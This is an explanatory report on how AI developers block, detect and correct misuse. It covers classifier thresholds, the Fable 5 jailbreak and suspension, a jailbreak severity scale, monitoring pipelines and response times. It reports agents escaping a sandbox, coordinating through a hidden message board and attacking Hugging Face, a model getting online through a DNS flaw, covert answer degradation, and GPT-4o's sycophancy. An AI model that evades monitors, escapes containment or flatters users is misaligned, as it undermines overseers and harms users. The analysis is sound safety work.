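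Nobody tried to evade the classifiers in that benchmark. In another test, Anthropic had an automated attacker try to get its models to complete short hacking tasks. The attacker had up to 400 turns and could rewind whenever it was blocked. It completed 73% of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, both with their default safeguards, and 5% with Fable 5. Many of the tasks were simple, which makes the attacker look more capable than it is, but all three models were tested on the same tasks.

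When a classifier fires in Anthropic's own apps, an older, less capable model (Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Programmers who call Fable 5 from their own software get a refusal and a reason by default, and have to set up the fallback themselves. With the fallback, a user whose harmless question is blocked by mistake still gets a good answer. However, harmful requests also go to Opus 4.8, with whatever safeguards that model has. The fallback therefore blocks access only to what Fable 5 can do beyond Opus 4.8. This is why Anthropic concludes only that Fable 5 adds no hacking ability relative to Opus 4.8, which is a narrower claim than saying it can't help a hacker.

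### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Because harmful requests are rare, live blocking produces mostly false alarms, just as log review does. In a hypothetical example, 10 of a million requests are harmful, and the classifier blocks 99% of those and 0.05% of the harmless ones. It would block about 10 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones, so only about 2% of the requests it blocks would be harmful.

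In general, if *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* the share of harmless requests that it flags, then

share of flagged requests that are harmful = hc / (hc + (1 − h)f)

When *h* is tiny, the share of flagged requests that are harmless depends mostly on *f*. Even if *f* fell tenfold to 0.005%, the classifier would still flag about 50 harmless requests for every 10 harmful ones. Raising *c* barely improves this ratio, and doing so can greatly increase *f*. Suppose the developer adjusts the classifier to catch 99.9% of harmful requests, but it then also flags 1% of harmless ones. It would block 10,000 harmless requests per million instead of 500, and stop only 0.09 more harmful ones. That is about 100,000 more harmless requests blocked for each additional harmful request stopped. This tradeoff would not be worth making to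 stop an insult, but it could be to stop working instructions for causing an epidemic.

With log review, the developer's staff have to read through the false positives. With live blocking, false positives affect users instead, and users never see the 10 harmful requests that justify the other 500 blocks. A chat user usually gets a slightly worse answer, but an agent partway through a long task can lose the whole job. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on two benchmarks of office and computer work with its safeguards on and counted any task in which they intervened as a zero, according to the notes on the results in *Made with Fable 5.1*.

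Published block rates are easy to misread because they can count either requests or sessions. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. If 5% of sessions are affected, and each session has 20 requests with the same independent chance *q* of being blocked, then 1 − (1 − q)²⁰ = 0.05, and *q* is about 0.26%, or one request in 390. Reporting the figure as 5% of requests would then overstate the request rate nearly twentyfold. The average also hides differences between users, since a security analyst may be blocked several times in a morning while a novelist may never be blocked.

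### A launch with a wide margin

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, its first model of this class, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, under the name Project Glasswing. It said it hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company moved staff from other teams in the month before launch and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June.

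The classifiers were not precise by then, so Anthropic made them broad. A classifier in effect scores each request and blocks everything above a cut-off. Moving the cut-off takes minutes, but improving the scoring so that a nurse's question and a poisoner's get different scores takes new rules, expert advice, new training examples and another round of test attacks. A developer without time for this can lower the cut-off until even a crude classifier misses very little, and accept blocking many harmless requests. Anthropic calls the probably harmless requests that it blocks anyway a "safety margin", and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

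The biology classifier was the broadest and blocked almost everything. Anthropic later explained that waiting for a more refined classifier would have delayed general access "by weeks or months". The system card gives the same reason for the other classifiers, which put coverage ahead of precision so that Fable could launch sooner. The broad blocking inconvenienced some customers but avoided a delay for all of them. This tradeoff suits a company in a race, since most of the programmers and office workers it especially wants as customers never encounter the extra blocking.

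Lowering the classifier's cut-off is also a better way to release a model quickly than leaving gaps in its safeguards, but it only helps with requests that look a little suspicious. A well-disguised request may not look suspicious at all, and then only a better classifier will catch it. Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers to hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts, and promised to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. AISI, which was still testing when the model went on sale, found within a few hours a jailbreak for single questions about hacking. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to produce several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get a complete one.

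Haste also affected the safeguard meant to stop Fable 5 from helping other companies build frontier models. At first, when Anthropic's classifiers flagged such work, they made Fable's answers less effective without telling the user, rather than blocking the request or handing it to Opus. Customers therefore could not tell whether a poor answer was the model's best. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes a widely read blog, quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, a figure separate from the blocks on hacking and biology. Two days after launch, Anthropic apologised and switched to the visible fallback. In a statement that Willison reproduces, the company explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, whereas an invisible one can be narrower and ship sooner.

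### The reported jailbreak and the suspension

On Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using the models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic objected the same day that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that defenders use the same ability in other models every day.

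Anthropic reported that in its later tests, many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Amazon and the government had the report and could repeat the comparison.

In Anthropic's terms, the jailbreak was minor. A *minor* jailbreak gets past the classifier only within the safety margin, where the blocked requests are probably harmless anyway. A *narrow harmful* jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a *universal* one unlocks a whole class of them. On this view, a wide margin also acts as a buffer, because an attacker who pushes the boundary back a little gains access only to things that weren't dangerous to begin with.

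Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure applies only to the one technique in the report, so it is weak evidence of how many harmful requests the classifier stops in general. Repeated attempts could also succeed. If the block failed in a full 1% of tries, and each try were independent, someone who tried a hundred times would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that in the few cases that get through, the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

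The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If both judgements are right, the patch was a poor trade on safety grounds alone, because it interrupted ordinary programmers more often to block something that weaker models would do for anyone who asked. But the patch may have been needed to get the model back on sale.

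The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it.

### What Fable 5 allows and blocks

With the model back on sale, Anthropic published the rules its hacking classifiers are meant to follow. They sort requests into four classes.

| Class | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
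|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data out of a victim's network | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Attacking a company's systems to test them, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block it until Anthropic has better ways to confine access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Let many requests through, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
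| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, analysing logs, taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow it; a block is probably a false positive |

The prohibited class includes some activities that defenders regularly practise, such as evading antivirus software. Anthropic bans these because attackers gain far more from the help than defenders do. In the high-risk class, a legitimate request and a criminal one can be worded identically. They differ in who is asking and whether the system's owner has agreed, and a classifier can't determine either from the text.

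The boundary between high-risk and low-risk work also depends on other companies' products. Finding a flaw counts as high-risk if no other widely available model could find it, and as low-risk if many could. As rival models improve, more of what Fable 5 can do becomes acceptable under this rule, even if Fable 5 doesn't change.

### Grading a jailbreak

Anthropic's dispute with the government was partly about terminology, since there was no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. In the same post, Anthropic proposed an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

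The level is based on four scores. *Capability gain* measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score requires output at the level of a domain expert, or a large speed-up for one, with severe consequences if misused. *Breadth* measures how many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. *Ease of weaponisation* measures how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. *Discoverability* measures how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique, so a public one gets the top score and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

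The graders add up the scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the finding is CJS-0, however broad or easy the jailbreak is, and they cannot raise it. Otherwise they may raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak exposed a serious new flaw in widely used software, if no fix is in sight, or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with other open jailbreaks.

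Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell then, before any other tool could, would score as serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same reasoning, if weaker models really could do everything in Amazon's report, the jailbreak that set off a 19-day suspension would be CJS-0.

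The scale is useful for deciding which of fifty reported jailbreaks to fix first. It is a weaker measure of danger because it scores each jailbreak against what attackers can already get from other models. If five companies release models within a few months of one another and all five can be jailbroken into finding serious new flaws, every jailbreak after the first adds little and scores low, even though attackers as a group are much better off than they were a year earlier. A developer slightly behind its rivals could always report mild jailbreaks.

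A technique's score also has to be updated if someone posts the technique online, because its discoverability can go from zero to the maximum that day, and the response then has to speed up. For the most severe class, Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity, and it was setting up a team to monitor the channels for reports around the clock.

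### Narrowing the margin

Anthropic had said from the start that it would shrink the margin, and it did so in three steps. On 7 August it replaced the biology classifier. Staff had rewritten the rules the classifier learns from to describe harmless uses in detail, then consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's testing, biology questions triggered the fallback about 85% less often. Questions about symptoms or laboratory results now mostly reached Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, so Fable 5 remained of little use to professional biologists.

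Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and new hacking classifiers at the start of September. It told users of its coding tool, Claude Code, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session on average. Part of this drop came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, rather than from a more accurate classifier. Requests to write exploits or to test a company's defences by attacking them still go to Opus. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5.1's safeguards trigger more often than Opus 5's, which it chose deliberately because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking.

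The third step came in November with Fable 5.2. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that it blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before.

Outsiders can notice when blocks become rarer because they run into fewer of them, but they have much less evidence for judging the claim that the safeguards are equally strong. In June, Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a *universal* jailbreak for Fable 5. In September, it said it had found no evidence of a *critical-severity* jailbreak for Fable 5.1. If "critical" means the top level of the draft scale, the September statement does not rule out jailbreaks rated "high".

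Customers had been pushing for this. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the interventions as a major complaint among developers. It quotes Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. Competition therefore rewards a wide margin at launch, because the model goes on sale sooner, and a narrow one afterwards, because blocked customers can leave.

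Security professionals complained more pointedly that overblocking hurts the people who protect everyone else. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO, a trade publication for security managers, that in his first tests Fable 5 handed his routine work to Opus 4.8, including incident response and basic forensics. Anthropic itself classifies most of that work as benign. Overblocking hurts security teams more than criminals, because a criminal will spend a week looking for a jailbreak or switch to a model with weaker safeguards, while a hospital's security team has systems to run and will accept the answer it gets.

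Mowshowitz defended the wide margin in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He argued that without a Fable that hands 5% of sessions to Opus, users would have had Opus all the time, not a Fable that hands over 1%. This argument is convincing for June, when Lee was surprised but lost nothing he had had in May, and other users gained a better model. It is weaker for programmers who call the model from their own software, because a false positive by default gives them a refusal rather than a switch to Opus. It also gets weaker with time, because once attackers can get similar abilities from another company's model, defenders limited to Opus are worse off than before.

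### Limiting who gets the model

When a classifier can't tell a criminal from a security tester by their words, someone can check identities instead. In June, Mythos 5 went only to the members of Project Glasswing, with the hacking classifiers off. The developer or its partners vet each organisation before it gets an account, and applicants that fail can't send requests. This preventive safeguard leaves the model's dangerous ability intact but keeps most people from using it.

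Anthropic has since turned the arrangement into standing programmes. Its Cyber Verification Program first gave vetted defenders Opus and Sonnet models with looser safeguards, and its Life Sciences Verification Program does something similar for biologists while leaving other safeguards in place. By November, organisations could apply to either programme for access to Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). However, vetting people one at a time is slow, and in September Mythos 5.1 was still available only to a set of US organisations. Small and foreign defenders are the most likely to miss out, though they may need the help as much as a large American software company does.

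Identity checks have their own weaknesses. An approved employee can misuse the model or lose a password to someone who will. The checks also don't protect against the model's own behaviour, because they vet only the customer. The Mythos 5 agent that attacked outsiders in July was being used by AISI, a highly trustworthy user.

The worst failure would be theft of the model's parameters, which would let the thief run the model without classifiers or an account. Anthropic thinks a determined attempt by a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unguarded biological abilities this way. It does not believe such states are currently prioritizing this.

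## Finding and correcting harm after it has happened

Some harmful uses get past every block, often because no single request looks harmful. Suppose a man poses online as a surgeon on an oil rig and uses a chatbot to write love letters to widows. Each letter looks harmless by itself, so the model writes it and no classifier stops it. Ten days after he starts, one widow sends him $8,000 for a flight home.

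After a user has cheated a woman with an AI system's help, the developer can still find him and keep him from cheating another. To do so, it must have logs of his conversations, and a program or a person must flag them as suspicious. A reviewer must then read them and judge what he is doing, and the developer must act on that judgement.

### From a log entry to a closed account

Logging takes no time, but logs have gaps. Some business customers have contracts that require the developer to keep no copy of their conversations, and developers delete many other records after a set period to protect users' privacy. If a romance scammer writes his letters through an app built by one of those customers, the developer can't look him up later. A developer's logs also cover only its own product. OpenAI's misuse report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such activity seldom stays on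 one platform and that some operators use different AI models at different stages. The scammer might write his letters with one chatbot, make his photographs with another and talk to his victims on a messaging service, so that each company sees only a part that looks harmless.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets the frontier AI laws of California and the European Union, lists several ways it may learn of an incident: automated monitoring, concerns raised by staff, user complaints, notices from regulators or the press, and reviews of activity on and off its platform. Many of these are slow because they depend on somebody recognising the harm and connecting it with the model. A widow cheated by a man who used a chatbot to write his letters will know at most that he cheated her. She may be too ashamed to tell anyone, and if she does report it, she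 will go to her bank or the police, who have no reason to suspect that a chatbot was involved.

An automated classifier that scores one conversation at a time will miss a romance scammer, because each conversation contains only love letters. The fraud becomes visible when monitoring links the conversations and finds one account writing to eleven women as the same surgeon. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an approach that suits such cases, in which investigators look for patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges. A detector that waits until an account has written to eleven women will raise fewer false alarms than one that waits for three, but it will also give the scammer more time to deceive them.

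Next, a person has to read what the software flagged. In the earlier example of log review, the classifier flagged 100 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones each day. At ten minutes each, reading them would occupy about 210 people working eight-hour days. A company with 20 reviewers would get through about a tenth of them. Developers therefore use a stronger and more expensive AI system to screen the flagged conversations before staff read them. Suppose this system clears 99% of the harmless conversations and, by mistake, 5 of the 100 harmful ones. The staff then receive 100 harmless and 95 harmful conversations, which about four people can read in a day. Nobody will read the other five harmful conversations, which are probably the best disguised.

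The reviewer must then judge what the letters mean. A novelist writing about a con artist would produce much the same text, and the log does not show whether any money changed hands. A wrong ban loses the company a customer, so the reviewer may want more evidence or a colleague's opinion, and either can take days. The systemic risks in OpenAI's framework include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A company that handles the most serious cases first will also be slow to reach a romance scam.

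Once the company acts, it can close the account, patch the system to block the same trick, withdraw the model or inform the authorities. Closing the account is quick, but the man can open another or use a rival's chatbot. In its 2025 report, OpenAI described operators who switch between models, and linked one whose activity it had already disrupted to an operation that Anthropic later exposed. A patch would protect more people, but one that blocked these letters would also block many honest ones. Withdrawing a model over one swindler would be out of proportion. Only a report to the police or the bank gives the widow some chance of getting her money back, but the law requires developers to report only some incidents, mostly far more serious ones.

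*Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 paper on what a developer should do when a released model proves dangerous, bases its method on how companies respond to cyberattacks. It recommends that developers prepare their corrections in advance. Preparation matters because many of the delays described here happen while people decide what to do. A company that has already settled who may restrict a model, and on what evidence, does not have to argue about it while the harm continues.

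### How fast OpenAI's internal monitoring works

Developers publish little about how long it takes to find and correct harm. OpenAI released some of the most specific figures in the second half of 2026, but they cover models in training, testing and research inside the company, not products on sale.

The July attack on Hugging Face prompted the changes. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the agents had worked together for months beforehand and left one another notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told the magazine that closely watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI had mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest, so some training runs and other jobs in which models used tools went unmonitored.

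OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the replacement. As in Anthropic's checks for hacking, small classifiers read the model's internal activity and pass anything worrying to a more powerful system, in this case automated investigators that examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, which OpenAI expects to pause the activity unless they can establish that the alarm is false. Unlike in the case of the love letters, where the activity continues until somebody shows that it is harmful, a slow or undecided reviewer here causes a needless pause instead of more harm.

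*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes the separate system OpenAI uses to stop research jobs. A central service called Control Room gives every job an identification number. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the number is still valid. OpenAI stops a job by cancelling its number. This takes effect after a short delay because a cache, a temporary store, helps handle the volume of requests. If Control Room breaks down, every job loses access to the models.

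| Step | OpenAI's figure | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 30 minutes, as a goal | From the moment the monitoring picks up worrying activity until staff get an alert |
| Pause | 30 minutes, as a rule for staff | From a highest-priority alert until staff either rule it false or pause the activity |
| Halt | 35 seconds at most | From the decision to stop a research job until the model produces no more output for it |
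| Cost | About 20% more computing | Relative to the computing spent on running the monitored models |

The 30 minutes for an alert start when monitoring detects the activity, and OpenAI's *Control Room* measures its 35 seconds from the decision to intervene. Neither period starts when the model does something wrong, and detecting the problem and deciding whether to intervene can take far longer than either.

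In September 2026, an OpenAI training run did not stop until about two and a half hours after an alert that its model had got online. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the model had exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the internet's address system, and that a person started reviewing the alert after three minutes. If this was a highest-priority alert, staff exceeded the limit OpenAI had set in August by about two hours. Control Room, which OpenAI announced in November, can shorten only the part of such a delay that follows the decision to stop.

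OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack through the new monitoring. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to contain them. That was more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, so even a response as slow as September's would have come a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but the replay was an easier test than a live attack, because OpenAI built the system with that attack in mind and agents in a recording cannot change their behaviour to avoid a new monitor.

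The 20% cost of monitoring varies widely between jobs. At that rate, a company that spent $1 billion a year running a released model would spend another $200 million monitoring it, while a rival that didn't monitor its model could charge less. Ordinary chat probably needs less scrutiny than an agent that can attack other computers, so the figure for a product might be much lower. For products on sale, Raj reports only that OpenAI runs them on more centralised systems, which already have tools for taking a model down. An episode in 2025 shows more clearly how quickly the company can correct a released product.

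### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such updates by scoring the model's answers with a set of reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting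 the flattery.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual checks on the update. The automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. None of the tests that decided on release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

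The only warning came from experienced OpenAI staff, who talk to each new model before launch. Some of them thought that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impression and its numbers. It launched the update because the signals from users were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's good A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked, because the tests' measures included thumbs-up ratings, which had also just become a training signal. A model that had learned to get thumbs-ups by flattering people would therefore do well in the tests because of this fault. The expert testers' doubts were vaguer, but they did not depend on these ratings.

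Users noticed ChatGPT's sycophancy within days. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was endorsing delusions and destructive ideas, and growing concern among AI experts and former executives. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a test reported by Bloomberg in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations to celebrate dizziness and hunger pangs, and the model supplied them. Nothing would have stopped the model from answering a real patient the same way.

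OpenAI had begun the rollout on Thursday 24 April and spent the weekend monitoring early usage and feedback. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. This quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because switching faster might have caused new faults. The first correction came a little over three days after the first users got the update, and the full correction after about five days.

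OpenAI rolled back the sycophantic GPT‑4o update quickly for a company that had to notice the problem, agree on it and replace its main product. But ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in 10,000 of them was vulnerable to real harm from this kind of encouragement, that makes 50,000 people. The rollback changed the answers they got on Tuesday, but it did nothing for anyone who had already acted on the model's encouragement.

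The fault was also unusually easy to spot because it appeared in ordinary conversations and users shared the silliest examples. A model that gave dangerous medical advice once in 100,000 conversations would have produced far fewer complaints, and they would have looked like isolated mistakes. Users in the A/B test liked the flattery, which suggests that many people who received it saw nothing to report.

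OpenAI promised afterwards to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, as grounds for blocking a release even when other metrics looked good. Nearly a year and a half later, it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over deception and overstepping, which fits that promise.

### What had already spread by October 2026

A company can withdraw a flattering model, but it has much less control over what people have done with its models' answers, as two influence campaigns show. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had dealt with a Russian operation, which it named Dark Clark, and an Iranian one, which it named Bogus Bylines.

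The Russians ran a think tank called the Social Research Center, supposedly devoted to the Indian diaspora in Latin America. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, they recruited local researchers who apparently did not know whom they worked for. The operators also used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, so they used VPNs to disguise their location.

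By the time OpenAI announced the bans, several of their stories had already been out for months. 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian newspaper report based on NBC News, gives two examples. In March, a TikTok video falsely claimed that Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. In May, during protests in Bolivia, the group circulated a fake recording in which an employee of the state water company supposedly announced that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off the water to La Paz. Bolivia's government had to issue a denial.

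WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes another hoax, in which the operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and got schools to organise activities featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish news story about it led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest barring entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

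The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered their articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran, to small and medium-sized publications. Nearly 100 pieces appeared in about a dozen outlets, the first in July 2025 and the last in October 2026. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms* reports that the publisher of the *Port St. Joe Star* ran one article without checking who the author was because it came through PeaceVoice, which had supplied the paper for years. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes or replies.

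OpenAI rated the Russian campaign a five on a six-point impact scale, the highest rating it had given to a campaign it disrupted, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. The operators used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, which helped OpenAI work out what the group was doing. But the reports were unreliable. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* notes that OpenAI could not confirm all of the claims and that the operators had asked its models to find incidents they could falsely take credit for. So even a complete chat log can mislead a reviewer about what happened outside the chat.

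The investigators also benefited from the operators' carelessness. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told WXXI News that the Russians had used AI as a shortcut and that this "helped get them caught". A group that wrote its own reports would have left less evidence, and investigators would have had to pick out its other requests from millions of similar ones.

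The bans removed a tool the campaigns could partly do without. Local staff appear to have produced much of the think tank's published work, and AI-made fakes were a minority of the Russians' workload. OpenAI passed information on both operations to the authorities, some outlets removed the Iranian articles, and PeaceVoice tightened its rules on AI. People who had already read the articles or heard the recording about the water may never learn that the material was fake.

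In its governance framework, OpenAI argues that monitoring after release works better against influence operations than testing a model beforehand. This is reasonable, because asking a chatbot to polish an essay about a war is harmless in itself, and no test of the model could reveal that the essay's supposed author does not exist. But monitoring finds campaigns only after they have begun. The first Iranian article appeared 15 months before OpenAI announced the bans, though the operators may not have used ChatGPT from the start.

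### Learning from the first users

A staged release can limit how many people first encounter the faults that tests miss. The developer gives the model to a small group, watches what happens and then widens access step by step. OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o episode that its tests would not catch everything and that real use helps it find subtle problems. Under its framework, OpenAI similarly treats the dangerous abilities that testers draw out of a model in one round as a lower bound on what users may draw out later.

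A company's own staff can be the first group to use a new model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides development and release into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Employees can report odd behaviour to the people who built the model. But they do not represent the public well, since few of them will use it to commit fraud or ask it whether to stop taking their medication.

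How well a staged release works depends on how common the harm is and how often victims report it. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million weekly users and a new version seriously harms one user in a million each week. A full release would harm about 500 people in the first week. If a tenth of them complained, the developer would get 50 reports and could probably see a pattern. A release to 1% of users would harm about five people in that week, but there would be only about a 40% chance of getting any reports, and a single complaint among thousands is easy to dismiss. Ten weeks at 1% would harm about 50 people and produce about five reports. Staging can therefore greatly reduce the harm, but mostly when developers are willing to wait or look for the harm themselves instead of relying on complaints.

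A developer must also measure the right thing. GPT-4o went through a small trial first, but the trial made the release more likely because the company was measuring whether people liked the model. Short trials can also miss slow harms. If a chatbot makes lonely users more isolated over six months, a two-week trial will show only that they enjoy talking to it. Criminals may stay away until a model is open to everyone, so a trial with selected customers is weak evidence about misuse.

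When a developer corrects a fault only after it has caused harm, the first people harmed bear the harm that leads to protection for others. OpenAI planned to add an optional "alpha" phase for people who want to give it feedback, which is fairer than a trial whose participants don't know they are in one. But volunteers can consent only for themselves. If one of them uses the new model to defraud someone, the victim is exposed to the trial's risks without having agreed to them. Learning about faults this way may be acceptable when the harm is small and repairable, such as a wrong bill that the company can refund, but if the harm is fatal, the developer would learn about the fault from the first victims' deaths.

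### Models that nobody can recall

The developer of an open-weight model has no logs of how people use the copies they download, so it cannot find misuse by checking its own records. If someone commits a crime using a copy on his own computer, the police may catch him and never learn which model he used. The developer cannot take back the copies. It can publish a corrected version, but the criminal has no reason to install it.

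Some detection is still possible with open-weight models. Many people use them through hosting companies, which can log requests and ban customers. Banks, newspapers and the police may still notice a fraud or a fake article by its effects. Outside researchers can also examine an open-weight model in ways that a closed one does not permit, and may find a flaw that its makers missed. None of these methods can correct the copies that people hold privately.

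Commenting on the GPT-4o episode, a speaker identified as Roetzer told the Marketing AI Institute that nobody could have rolled the model back if it had been open source. He was right, but the same central control that let OpenAI withdraw the update had also let it change the model for hundreds of millions of people within two days. Users of an open-weight model get a faulty update only if they install it, so they are less exposed to a developer's mistakes in later versions. Being able to refuse updates offers no protection when the original version has a dangerous ability, because the people most likely to misuse that ability will keep the old copy.

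## When detection can stand in for prevention

A detective safeguard can protect people as well as a preventive one if somebody notices the trouble and stops it before the harm becomes irreversible. In the earlier examples, a developer that needs a day to act can stop the user with the ransom program in time, but not the one with the faked photograph.

### The timing condition

People who guard buildings work to the same rule. *UFC 4-021-02NF*, a US military standard for alarm and surveillance systems, calls for guards to respond to a detected intrusion before the intruder has had time to do damage. Schwartau, a security writer who applied the idea to computer networks in 1999, puts it as

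P > D + R

where *P* is the time for which a barrier holds, *D* the time it takes to detect the attack and *R* the time it takes to respond. His example is a jewellery shop. If the alarm goes off after one second and the police arrive two minutes later, D + R is 121 seconds. An ordinary shop window holds for practically no time, so the robbers have about two minutes to fill their bags. Glass that held for three minutes would let the police get there first. The glass only has to last until they arrive, so a town with slow police needs thicker glass.

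Fast detection helps little without a fast response. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) gives the example of an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot who hijacked his own flight to Rome in February 2014 and took it to Geneva. He reported the hijacking to ground control himself, so detection took almost no time. But the Swiss Air Force did not operate before 8:00, so it could not escort the plane, which landed at 6:02. OpenAI's training run in September 2026 had a similar gap between the alert and the halt.

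Farhang and Grossklags also examined a public database of data breaches up to 2016. In the 150 hacking and malware incidents with an exact discovery time, the victims took 198 days on average to discover the intrusion. Only four records gave exact times for both the theft and its discovery, and in all four the data was stolen between three days and about ten months before the discovery. This is weaker evidence against detection than it looks, because a company that stops an intruder before he takes anything usually has no breach to disclose, so the database contains few cases in which detection was fast enough.

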